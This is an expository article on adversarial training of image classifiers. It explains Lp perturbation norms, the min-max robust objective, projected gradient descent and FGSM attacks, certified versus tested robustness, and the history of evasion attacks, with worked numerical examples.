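# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent: the min-max method, the Lp ball and their limits

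## Adversarial examples and the norms that measure them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical case, in which a network recognises a photograph of a pig but labels it an airliner once a pattern too faint to see is added.

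Adversarial training is a defence against such inputs. An attack algorithm alters inputs throughout training, and the model learns to give the right answer on those too. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches in many small steps and is restricted to an Lp ball, the set of all changes whose size stays under a fixed number. In *VanillaBench*, a comparison of 186 adversarially trained models, Bunzel (2026) calls adversarial training the most widely studied family of defences.

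### Images, classifiers and two gradients

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey-scale image of h by w pixels has h × w brightness values, and a colour image has three times as many, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Most work on adversarial examples divides these values by 255, so that they run from 0 to 1 and one step is about 0.004. The list, written x, is a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per value.

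The classifier is a function with adjustable numbers called weights, written together as θ. For each image, it computes one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest probability.

Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, and classifiers commonly use cross-entropy loss. This loss, written L(θ, x, y), is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label y. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

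This loss depends on both the weights and the image, so it has a gradient with respect to each, and backpropagation computes both. The gradient with respect to the weights gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training holds the images fixed and moves the weights in the opposite direction to lower the loss. The gradient with respect to the input has one entry per pixel value, and an attacker moves the pixel values along it to raise the loss while holding the weights fixed.

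A linear classifier with score w·x, the sum of each input value times its weight, shows why very small changes can matter. The gradient of the score with respect to the input is w, so an attacker who may change each value by at most ε does best by moving every value the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that with n values and weights of average size m, this moves the score by ε × m × n. With 3,072 values, weights all of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, each value contributes only 0.0003, but together they shift the score by 0.96. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels itself out and typically shifts the score by 0.017.

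Researchers had earlier guessed that adversarial examples were caused by the extreme non-linearity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these networks are instead too linear. They supported this with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack based on a linear approximation of the loss, which fooled a wide range of models.

### How researchers found them

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace the field of adversarial machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters with a few well-chosen changes of wording that left the message readable. For some years afterwards, many researchers thought that non-linear classifiers would be harder to fool. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it. Against a non-linear classifier, their most aggressive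 attack worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files, which they attributed to the non-linearity. Biggio and Roli argue that the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for any other kind.

Šrndić and Laskov helped develop a better attack within the year. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, the online copy of a 2013 paper) describes an attack that follows the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input. It turned a handwritten 3 into an image that the classifier labelled a 7, though it looked only faintly like one. With PDF files, the attacker could add keywords but not remove them, and adding 5 to 10 nearly always got a malicious file past a linear classifier. An attacker who could not see the model but trained a substitute on 100 samples did almost as well.

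Biggio and colleagues' neural networks at first seemed much safer than their other classifiers because the networks' scores hardly changed across large regions. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stopped at once. When the researchers added a term that drew each malicious file towards known harmless ones, the search continued and far more files evaded detection.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same thing in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, while studying what deep networks learn, with no attacker in mind. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network label x + r as l, keeping all pixel values between 0 and 1. According to Biggio and Roli, they expected visible changes to the object or its background. The changes they found were almost imperceptible, for every network and image they tried. In one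 of their figures, the image classifier AlexNet labels randomly chosen photographs "ostrich" after changes too faint to see. The term "adversarial examples" comes from this paper.

Two of its results rule out general sensitivity to noise and a single unlucky training run as explanations for these errors. On handwritten digits, changes with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced two small networks to 0% accuracy, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in either. The altered digits also fooled other networks between 2% and 87% of the time, depending on the pair. Some fooled networks trained on different images.

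### Why stopping one attack proved little

Defences followed quickly, and most of them failed. Defensive distillation is the best-documented case. The defender trains one network with its logits divided by a constant, which softens the softmax, and then trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities for the training images instead of the labels. This reduced the success rate of known attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

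Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why distillation had seemed to work. It makes the logits so large that the softmax returns probabilities very close to 0 and 1, where its gradient nearly vanishes. They scaled the logits back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and got the network to assign the label they wanted to 96.4% of images. Their longer paper from the same year, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), introduced three new attacks that succeeded on 100%. Distillation had left the adversarial examples in place and only spoiled the gradients that lead to them, an effect now called gradient masking.

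A claim of robustness covers every possible attack, and one failed attack rules out only one of them. That attack may not even have been a good one to try. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that existing attacks and their settings were developed against existing defences, so they may well work badly against a new defence for reasons unrelated to its strength.

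*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the defender first fix a set S of allowed changes, called the perturbation set, which should contain only changes that leave the right answer as it was. The defender then aims for a model that withstands every change in S, whatever algorithm finds it. This requires deciding which changes count as small.

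### Four measures of size

Write δ for the change, so that the altered image is x + δ. The usual measures of its size are Lp norms. For p of 1 or more, the formula is

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p).

As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and the limit is the L∞ norm. L0 is a count and not strictly a norm, because doubling a change does not double its L0 size, but researchers group it with the Lp norms. The table gives the sizes of two changes to a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values.

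| Norm | What it measures | Three values change, by 0.1, −0.2 and 0.2 | Every value changes by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many values change | 3 | 3,072 |
| L1 | The sum of the changes, ignoring signs | 0.5 | 96.4 |
| L2 | Ordinary straight-line length | 0.3 | 1.74 |
| L∞ | The largest single change | 0.2 | 0.031 |

The first change is more than six times the size of the second by L∞, but much smaller by the other three norms. Papers also measure size in slightly different ways, which affects the numbers. Carlini and Wagner, for instance, count altered pixels for L0, so a change to all three colours of one pixel counts once. The "distortion" in Szegedy and colleagues is an average per pixel. For a digit of 784 pixels, multiplying it by 28, the square root of 784, gives the L2 length, so their 0.06 is an L2 length of about 1.7.

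An Lp ball is the set of all changes whose Lp norm is at most ε, the attacker's budget. If the attacker could change only two pixel values, the L∞ ball would be a square, the L2 ball a disc and the L1 ball a square standing on its corner. The shape affects what an attack looks like. Biggio and Roli note that an attack under an L2 or L∞ limit tends to spread a faint blur over the whole picture, while an L1 limit favours heavy changes to a few pixels, like grains of salt and pepper. The choice of norm can be more obvious outside images. For the PDF files, the L1 norm was the number of keywords the attacker had added.

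### Datasets and their usual budgets

Research on adversarial examples repeatedly uses three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes at 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet contains large photographs in 1,000 classes. Networks commonly take these in at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values across three colour channels.

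For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used an L∞ budget of 0.3, about 76 of the 255 brightness steps. The digits are close to pure black and white, and Goodfellow and colleagues observed that people can still read them after changes of about this size. But an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so that no classifier can tell the digits apart.

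Perturbation budgets for photographs are much smaller. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, uses 8/255 under L∞ or 0.5 under L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 under L∞ for ImageNet. These figures come from earlier papers and were chosen so that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the ball. A small norm may not match what people see as similar, however.

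Neither of the two CIFAR-10 balls contains the other, so a result for one budget does not necessarily hold for the other. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 length of 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which is three and a half times the L2 budget of 0.5. An attacker under the L2 limit could change only 254 of the 3,072 values by 8/255, or all of them by 2.3/255, but could also change a single value by 0.5, sixteen times what the L∞ limit allows. The L2 length also depends on the number of values. On ImageNet, changing every value by 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit, gives an L2 length of about 6.1.

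### Threat models, clean accuracy and robust accuracy

A full threat model specifies the attacker's goal and knowledge as well as the perturbation set, which defines what the attacker may change. In an untargeted attack, the goal is any wrong label; in a targeted attack, it is one particular wrong label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it but may be able to send queries, and gray-box if the attacker's knowledge falls in between. In work on adversarial training, white-box means in practice that the attacker has the weights and can compute gradients.

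Researchers usually assume a white-box attacker, even where a real one would know less. Carlini and colleagues argue, as security engineers have since the nineteenth century, that nobody should count on a method staying secret, and that a system that withstands an informed attacker also withstands an ignorant one. They also want defenders to write down the threat model, because without it no experiment could show that a defence had failed. The threat model also limits what counts as a break. If a defender claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an L∞ attack whose changes exceed 1.5 in L2 is useful to know about but does not refute the claim.

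Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share that it labels correctly under every change in the perturbation set. Nobody can compute that exactly for a large network; Croce and colleagues note that with Lp balls the problem is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Papers instead report the share still labeled correctly after a particular attack. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might find a harmful change that the first one missed.

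Clean and robust accuracy can differ greatly. An ordinary MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues tested had a clean accuracy of 99.2%, but only 6.4% under FGSM with a budget of 0.3. Adversarial training reduces the gap but does not eliminate it. Among the 98 CIFAR-10 models that Bunzel lists for the L∞ budget of 8/255, published from 2018 to 2024, clean accuracy averages 87.5% and robust accuracy 53.4%, as measured with AutoAttack, a fixed group of four attacks. The most robust of these models has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Even that model correctly classifies about 18 of every 100 test images in their original form but misclassifies some version of them within the 8/255 budget.

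## The min-max objective and what it guarantees

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on average. If D is the distribution that supplies images x and their correct labels y, the problem is

min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) ],

where E stands for the average over pairs (x, y) from D. Mądry and colleagues put one more operation inside the average:

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

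For one image and fixed weights, the inner maximisation searches the perturbation set S for the change δ that raises the loss most. The label y stays the same throughout. The robust loss, ρ(θ), is the average of these highest losses over all images, or in practice over a finite training set. The outer minimisation searches for the weights that minimise ρ(θ). *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) also requires x + δ to be a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1.

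The order of the operations determines what the attacker can do. Since the maximum is inside the average, each image gets its own δ. If the maximum were outside the average, the attacker would have to use a single δ that maximizes the average loss over all images, which is a much weaker attack. The maximum is also inside the minimum, so the attacker knows the weights when choosing δ, as in a white-box attack. If S contains only δ = 0, the problem reduces to ordinary training.

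### Why random noise is a weak substitute

An approach that requires less computation is to add random noise from S to the training images, which replaces the maximum over S with an average. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so a model with a low robust loss also has a low average loss under any noise that stays inside S. But a low average loss does not guarantee a low robust loss, and in high dimensions the maximum can be much larger than the average.

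Random noise mostly cancels out, so most noisy copies of an image are about as easy to classify as the original, and some are easier. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST with ε = 0.25. A network with no defence misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples. The error was 86.2% after training with noise that moved each pixel up or down by the full ε, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. Training on FGSM examples reduced it to 17.9%.

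### From Wald to robust optimisation

Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950), a statistician must choose a rule for making decisions from data without knowing which distribution F produced the data. In one of Wald's examples, an inspector tests a sample from a batch of goods and must accept or reject the batch without knowing the proportion of defective units. Each rule's risk is its expected loss plus the cost of testing, and it depends on F. A minimax solution is a rule that minimizes the highest risk over all possible F. Wald thought a minimax solution was reasonable when prior probabilities for F do not exist or the experimenter does not know them, and he treated the problem as a two-player zero-sum game.

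Adversarial training takes its maximum over changes to each input, but this can also be written as a maximum over distributions, like Wald's. An attacker who may move every image by up to ε can turn the distribution D into any distribution those moves can produce, and the robust loss is the highest average loss among those distributions.

Robust optimisation is a more direct ancestor of the min-max objective. It deals with problems whose data are known only roughly, such as a production plan based on measured costs. The planner specifies an uncertainty set containing all the values the data might take, then looks for the plan with the best worst-case result. In *Understanding Adversarial Training*, Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015) applied this to neural networks by giving each training image its own uncertainty set, for example a norm ball around it. They replaced the loss with a linear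 approximation and alternated between changing the images to raise the loss and changing the weights to lower it.

In the same month, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015) published almost the same objective for any norm in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, also with a linear approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues had already described adversarial training as minimising a worst-case error. On MNIST, with an L2 budget of 1.5, the strongest attack used by Huang, Xu and colleagues cut the accuracy of an ordinary convolutional network to 50.1%. Their training method raised this to 96.3%, compared with about 90% for Goodfellow and colleagues' method. But all the attacks in that comparison were one-step, so the figures may be well above the true robust accuracy.

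Mądry and colleagues kept the existing min-max objective but replaced the one-step attack with a multi-step one. They argued that the new attack comes close enough to the true maximum for the objective to serve as a security guarantee.

### What a low robust loss rules out

With cross-entropy, if the highest loss over S for an image is below ln 2, or about 0.693, then no change in S can make the network misclassify that image. A loss below ln 2 means that the network gives the correct label a probability above one half, so no other label can have a higher one.

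The average loss also limits how often an attacker can succeed. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the share of images whose highest loss reaches 0.693 is at most ρ(θ)/0.693. A robust loss of 0.07 would mean that an attacker could succeed on at most about a tenth of images. The bound can overstate the attacker's success, because the correct label can have a probability below one half and still be the most likely one.

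This guarantee covers every attack that stays within S, including attacks not yet invented, but it applies only if the robust loss is low, which the objective alone does not ensure. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained classified only 45.8% of test images correctly under their strongest white-box attack, so more than half of the images had no guarantee.

The guarantee also depends on S, so "robust" has no meaning here until someone has chosen a norm and a budget. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls these choices modelling assumptions and adds that the objective requires stable predictions only around typical images from D, not across all possible pixel values. Enlarging S never lowers a given model's robust loss, because the maximum is then taken over more candidates.

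A low robust loss guarantees nothing about changes outside S, even those just outside it. Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and then attacked it with other budgets. Accuracy held up to 0.3 and dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets. A model may resist some changes outside its set, but that needs separate evidence. Whether a ball is the right set to use is also a separate question.

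### Tested and certified robustness

Nobody can usually compute the inner maximum for a deep network. An attack finds one change in S and the loss at that change, which is a lower bound on the maximum. A certificate is a proof that the loss stays below some value everywhere in S, which is an upper bound. So for every image,

loss found by an attack ≤ true maximum ≤ certified bound.

Tested robustness relies on the left-hand side and certified robustness on the right. Liang and colleagues note that attacks tend to overestimate robust accuracy, while certificates underestimate it.

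The results of Mądry and colleagues show how much a network's measured accuracy can change when only the attack changes. The table gives the accuracy of their two adversarially trained networks under increasingly thorough white-box attacks. A restart means running the attack again from another random starting point and keeping the best result.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
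| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM, one step | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | – | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | – | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | – |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | – |

Simple reasoning can sometimes reveal the error in a robustness test. Shaham and colleagues reported 70% accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.7. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that this budget is enough to turn every image the same grey, so a classifier can be right for only one class. The rest of the reported accuracy came from the weakness of the attack.

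A certificate must cover all of S without testing its members one by one. It usually bounds the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus that of a wrong class. If every such margin stays positive across S, the prediction cannot change. One method passes the whole set of allowed inputs through the network layer by layer. At each nonlinear unit, it replaces the exact set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler one. The final set contains every output the network can produce and some it cannot. Positive margins throughout this set therefore prove that the prediction cannot change, but a negative margin may come from an output the network cannot produce. Another method uses a limit K on how fast the margin can change with distance. For example, a margin of 2 with K = 10 cannot reach zero within a distance of 0.2. Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier, which returns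 the class that a base network picks most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ is added to the input. Its prediction is constant within an L2 distance of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the top class, p₂ is an upper bound on that of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Zhao stresses that all such bounds can be loose and may fail to certify a robust model.

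According to Liang and colleagues, mixed-integer programming can give exact answers for some small networks. Adversarial training with PGD does not come with a certificate of robustness. It lowers the loss at the changes PGD finds, and the robustness people report for such models is nearly always measured by testing.

### The linear case, solved exactly

For a linear classifier with two classes, the lower and upper bounds coincide. Let the labels be y = +1 and y = −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x + b. The margin is then y(w·x + b), which is positive when the prediction is right. A change δ adds y(w·δ) to it. Hölder's inequality states that w·δ is never larger in size than ‖w‖q × ‖δ‖p, where q is the dual of p, defined by 1/p + 1/q = 1, and some δ always reaches this limit. The lowest margin inside the ball is therefore

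y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖q.

The dual of L∞ is L1, the dual of L1 is L∞, and L2 is its own dual. Take w = (2, −1, 0.5), x = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), b = 0 and y = 1. The original margin is 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0. With ε = 0.3, the three balls give these results:

| Ball | Dual norm of w | Worst change δ | Worst margin | Budget at which the margin reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 3.5 | (−0.3, 0.3, −0.3) | −0.05 | 0.286 |
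| L2 | 2.29 | (−0.26, 0.13, −0.07) | 0.31 | 0.436 |
| L1 | 2 | (−0.3, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 0.5 |

The same classifier at the same point fails against an L∞ attacker but withstands L2 and L1 attackers, partly because the L∞ ball of radius 0.3 contains the L2 ball of that radius, which in turn contains the L1 ball. The last column gives the exact robust radii. No attack can succeed at an L∞ budget of 0.28, but one does at 0.29.

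For a linear classifier, FGSM finds the worst L∞ change exactly, because the gradient of a linear score is the same at every input. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error was 1.6% on the original images and 99% on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25, and no other L∞ attack with that budget could have raised the error further.

### The norm as a choice of regulariser

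Logistic regression trains a linear classifier with the loss ln(1 + e^(−margin)), the two-class form of cross-entropy. The loss falls as the margin grows, so the highest loss occurs at the lowest margin. The inner maximisation then disappears from the problem, which becomes

min over w and b of E[ ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖q)) ].

Huang and colleagues proved that this problem is still convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. The attacker's effect now appears in the objective as a term that grows with the size of the weights. This term resembles regularisation, the common practice of adding a penalty on large weights to the training loss, and the attacker's norm determines which weights it penalises.

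The choice of ball favours some kinds of classifier over others, even before any data come in. For example, one classifier might put a weight of 1 on a single input value, while another puts a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 values. Both weight vectors have an L2 norm of 1, so an L2 attacker with ε = 0.1 lowers either margin by 0.1. With the same ε, an L∞ attacker lowers the margins by 0.1 and 1, which favours the classifier that relies on one value. An L1 attacker lowers them by 0.1 and 0.01, which favours the one that spreads its weight.

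The term sits inside the loss, so it differs slightly from an ordinary penalty. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that it can fade once the classifier is confident enough. In the formula above, its pull on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), where m is the worst-case margin. This is about 0.51 at the example's margin of −0.05, but only 0.007 at a margin of 5. An L1 penalty added to the loss keeps pulling on the weights however large the margin is. On MNIST, they got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25, while an L1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of just 0.0025 kept the network's training error above 5%.

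Huang and colleagues likewise call adversarial training the weaker regulariser. When a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, ordinary logistic regression has no finite solution, because scaling up the weights always lowers the loss. Adversarial training guarantees a finite solution only if the classes are so close together that no linear classifier can separate them after the attacker moves the points.

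In other problems the match with ordinary regularisation is exact. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) reviews proofs that ridge and lasso regression, two standard forms of regularised regression, solve robust problems in which the data matrix is uncertain. In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) proved the same for the support vector machine, a linear classifier with the loss max(0, 1 − margin). If no linear classifier separates the data, adding the penalty c‖w‖ to this loss is equivalent to training against an attacker whose perturbations have dual norms that sum to at most c across the whole training set.

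Adversarial training gives the attacker a separate budget of ε for each image, so the total for 50,000 images is 50,000ε. Xu and colleagues consider separate budgets too conservative for noise, which rarely pushes every sample in its worst direction at once. But separate budgets seem the right description of an attacker who deliberately alters each input.

Designers can also add an explicit penalty to adversarial training. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) asked which norm this penalty should use. They derived exact formulas for linear classifiers on Gaussian data, in the limit where the numbers of examples and input values grow in a fixed ratio. They split the robust error into the ordinary error and the boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but an attacker can flip. Against L∞ attacks, an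 L1 penalty beat an L2 penalty when attack budgets were large and data scarce. As the ratio of examples to input values approached zero, the boundary error vanished under the L1 penalty but not under the L2 or L3 penalties.

With as many examples as input values, Vilucchio and colleagues found that the best exponent for the penalty's norm moved smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the L∞ budget grew, so a penalty between L2 and L1 worked best at intermediate budgets. They suggest that choices such as architecture and stopping time, which act as hidden regularisers in deep networks, may also matter more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Their theorems cover only linear models, so they do not establish this.

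For a deep network, the linear formula survives as an approximation. Zhao gives it as

max over ‖δ‖p ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + ε‖∇L‖q,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The gradient has taken the place of the weights, so adversarial training with a small budget acts roughly like a penalty on the input gradient, measured in the dual norm. The approximation is good only while that gradient stays nearly constant across the ball. Where the loss curves, the best direction at x may lead away from the maximum, and the attacker has to recompute the gradient along the way.

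## Projected gradient descent as the attacker inside training

PGD recomputes the gradient after every small step. In adversarial training, it runs on each image in a batch before the weight update and returns a perturbation δ that gives a high loss. Because the attack increases the loss, "ascent" would be more accurate, but researchers have kept the name "descent" from minimisation.

### One run of the attack

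The attack needs an image x, its label y, the current weights θ, a budget ε, a step size α and a number of steps k. For an L∞ ball, one run goes as follows:

1. Choose each entry of δ at random between −ε and ε, then clip as in step 5.
2. Run the network on x + δ and use backpropagation to compute g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at that point.
3. Add α to each entry of δ where g is positive, and subtract α where g is negative.
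4. If an entry of δ now lies outside the range −ε to ε, move it back to the nearer end. This is the projection.
5. Clip the pixel values of x + δ, raising any below 0 to 0 and lowering any above 1 to 1.

The attack repeats steps 2 to 5 k times. In one line, with Π standing for projection and clipping together, each repetition is

δ ← Π( δ + α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δ, y)) ).

For the L∞ ball, Liang and colleagues proved that projection and clipping give the same result in either order. Together they keep each entry of δ between max(−ε, −x) and min(ε, 1 − x), where x is the original value of that pixel. With ε = 8/255, a pixel of brightness 0.02 can fall by only 0.02 but rise by up to 0.031.

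Each attack step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so a 7-step attack adds seven forward-backward passes to the one the weight update already needs.

### The steepest step

For a small step v, the loss changes by about g·v. The best step of size α is the v that maximizes g·v subject to ‖v‖p ≤ α. This is the linear problem from the previous section, with the gradient in place of the weights.

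Under L∞, each entry of v has its own limit, so the attacker can maximise each term gᵢvᵢ separately. Each entry moves by the full α in the direction of the sign of gᵢ, which gives v = α·sign(g). Under L2, g·v equals ‖g‖₂ × ‖v‖₂ × cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two vectors. The product is largest when φ is zero, which gives v = αg/‖g‖₂, the normalised gradient scaled by α. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that under L1 the steepest step puts all of α into the single entry where the gradient is largest in absolute value.

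The table shows this for g = (3, −4) and α = 0.1. Its last column gives the result of projecting the change (0.4, 0.3) onto a ball of radius 0.3.

| Ball | Steepest step | Rise in loss, g·v | Projection of (0.4, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 | (0.3, 0.3) |
| L2 | (0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 | (0.24, 0.18) |
| L1 | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 | (0.2, 0.1) |

None of the three steps depends on the overall length of the gradient. This helps because the gradient can be tiny where a network is very confident, and a step proportional to it would barely change the input. It also makes α easier to choose, which is the reason Mądry and colleagues give for using the sign. But if the computed gradient is exactly zero, none of these rules gives a direction.

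### Projection, and why L1 is harder

Projection moves δ to the nearest point of the ball in Euclidean distance. For L∞, it clips each entry to the range −ε to ε. For L2, it multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂ if ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε and otherwise leaves δ unchanged. For L1, it shrinks every entry towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero, until the absolute values sum to ε. Finding that amount usually involves sorting the entries, so the time grows as d log d for d pixel values.

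Limits on pixel values complicate projection onto the L2 and L1 balls. Suppose the two original pixels are 0.9 and 0.5, so the first can rise by only 0.1, and the attack again has to bring (0.4, 0.3) back to a radius of 0.3. The nearest valid change in the L2 ball is (0.1, 0.283). Projecting first and then clipping gives (0.1, 0.18), which leaves much of the allowed radius unused. Clipping first and then projecting gives (0.095, 0.285), which is very close to the nearest valid change. Liang and colleagues also found in practice that both orders give a permitted change, neither is exact in general, and clipping first is a much better approximation.

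In the L1 version of this example, projecting and then clipping gives (0.1, 0.1), which uses only 0.2 of the 0.3 allowed. The nearest valid change is (0.1, 0.2). Croce and Hein showed that this shortcut, which earlier L1 attacks used, keeps the attack out of part of the permitted set. They also derived the exact projection and showed that it takes about as long as projecting onto the ball alone. The problem is worst for L1 because its budgets are large. On CIFAR-10 they used an L1 budget of 12, compared with the usual 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L∞.

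The steepest L1 step is also a problem because it changes only one value at a time, so ten steps alter at most ten of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Once pixel limits are taken into account, the best way to use the whole budget is to push the value with the largest gradient as far as it can go, then the next, until the budget runs out. For random images and a budget of 12, this changes more than 24 values on average. Croce and Hein considered even that too slow for a short attack. Their version starts by changing a fifth of all values at each step and reduces that share as the attack proceeds. L1 attacks therefore have an extra setting that L∞ and L2 attacks do not, the number of values to change at each step.

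### FGSM as a single step

FGSM is PGD with one step of size ε, starting from the original image:

δ = ε · sign(∇L(θ, x, y)).

This change cannot leave the ball, so it only needs clipping to valid pixel values. One step can be enough against an undefended network. Goodfellow and colleagues used a single step with ε = 0.007, less than 2 on the 0–255 brightness scale, to change the label an ImageNet classifier gave a photograph.

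FGSM relies on the gradient at x staying a good guide all the way to the edge of the ball. Mądry and colleagues' results for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network show how much that assumption can weaken the attack. With a budget of 8/255, the network still classified 32.7% of test images correctly under FGSM, but only 4.1% under 7-step PGD and 3.5% under 20-step PGD. When they plotted the loss along the line from an image to its altered version, FGSM's direction sometimes raised the loss faster at first, but PGD's always led to a higher loss at the edge of the ball. The difference matters even more in training, because a network trained only on FGSM examples may have no resistance to PGD.

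A made-up loss with two pixels shows what the extra steps do. Let the loss be

δ₁ − 3δ₁² + δ₂,

with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and both pixels mid-grey, so that clipping never applies. The gradient is (1 − 6δ₁, 1). At zero it is (1, 1), so FGSM moves both pixels by 0.3 and reaches a loss of 0.3 − 0.27 + 0.3 = 0.33. But raising the first pixel only helps up to δ₁ = 1/6, and FGSM has gone well past that.

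PGD with a step size of 0.1, also starting from zero, goes like this:

| Step | Gradient before the step | δ after the step | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.17 |
| 2 | (0.4, 1) | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.28 |
| 3 | (−0.2, 1) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.37 |
| 4 | (0.4, 1) | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.38 |
| 5 | (−0.2, 1) | (0.1, 0.3) | 0.37 |

At step 3 the first pixel reverses direction because its gradient has changed sign. At step 4 the second pixel would go to 0.4, but projection returns it to 0.3. The true maximum is about 0.383, at (1/6, 0.3). PGD never reaches it with a fixed step of 0.1, because the first pixel keeps alternating between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loss between 0.37 and 0.38. An attack can partly compensate by keeping the best change found so far instead of the last one. A step size of 0.05 gets closer, reaching 0.3825 after seven steps, but then it oscillates too.

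### Step size, number of steps and restarts

The attack can move a pixel no farther than the step size multiplied by the number of steps. A random start may put a pixel at one end of its range when the maximum is at the other, 2ε away. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of 2/255, which total 14/255, but the range is 16/255 wide. A pixel in the middle of the brightness scale whose gradient keeps the same sign throughout has a one in eight chance of starting too far from the end it is moving towards to reach it. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01. Nearly all pixels there are close to 0 or 1, so clipping narrows their ranges to about 0.3, which the attack can cross in 30 steps.

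Larger steps cover the distance sooner but overshoot more. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) used 20 steps of ε/4 on small images of clothing and found that the average loss levelled off before the last step. The loss can level off because the search has reached a maximum, but also because it is oscillating or stuck.

In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019), Gowal, Uesato and colleagues found that sign steps of fixed size, typically around ε/10, often gave reasonable results but were never the best choice for any model or dataset they had tried over a year. They usually started with Adam, an optimiser that bases each step on running averages of past gradients, and cut the step size tenfold halfway through and again at three quarters. They stress that these settings need tuning for each case. The number of steps needed also varies by image.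 When Liang and colleagues tested two more elaborate attacks, some images needed far more steps than the usual limit, and even 500 steps on CIFAR-10 could be too few.

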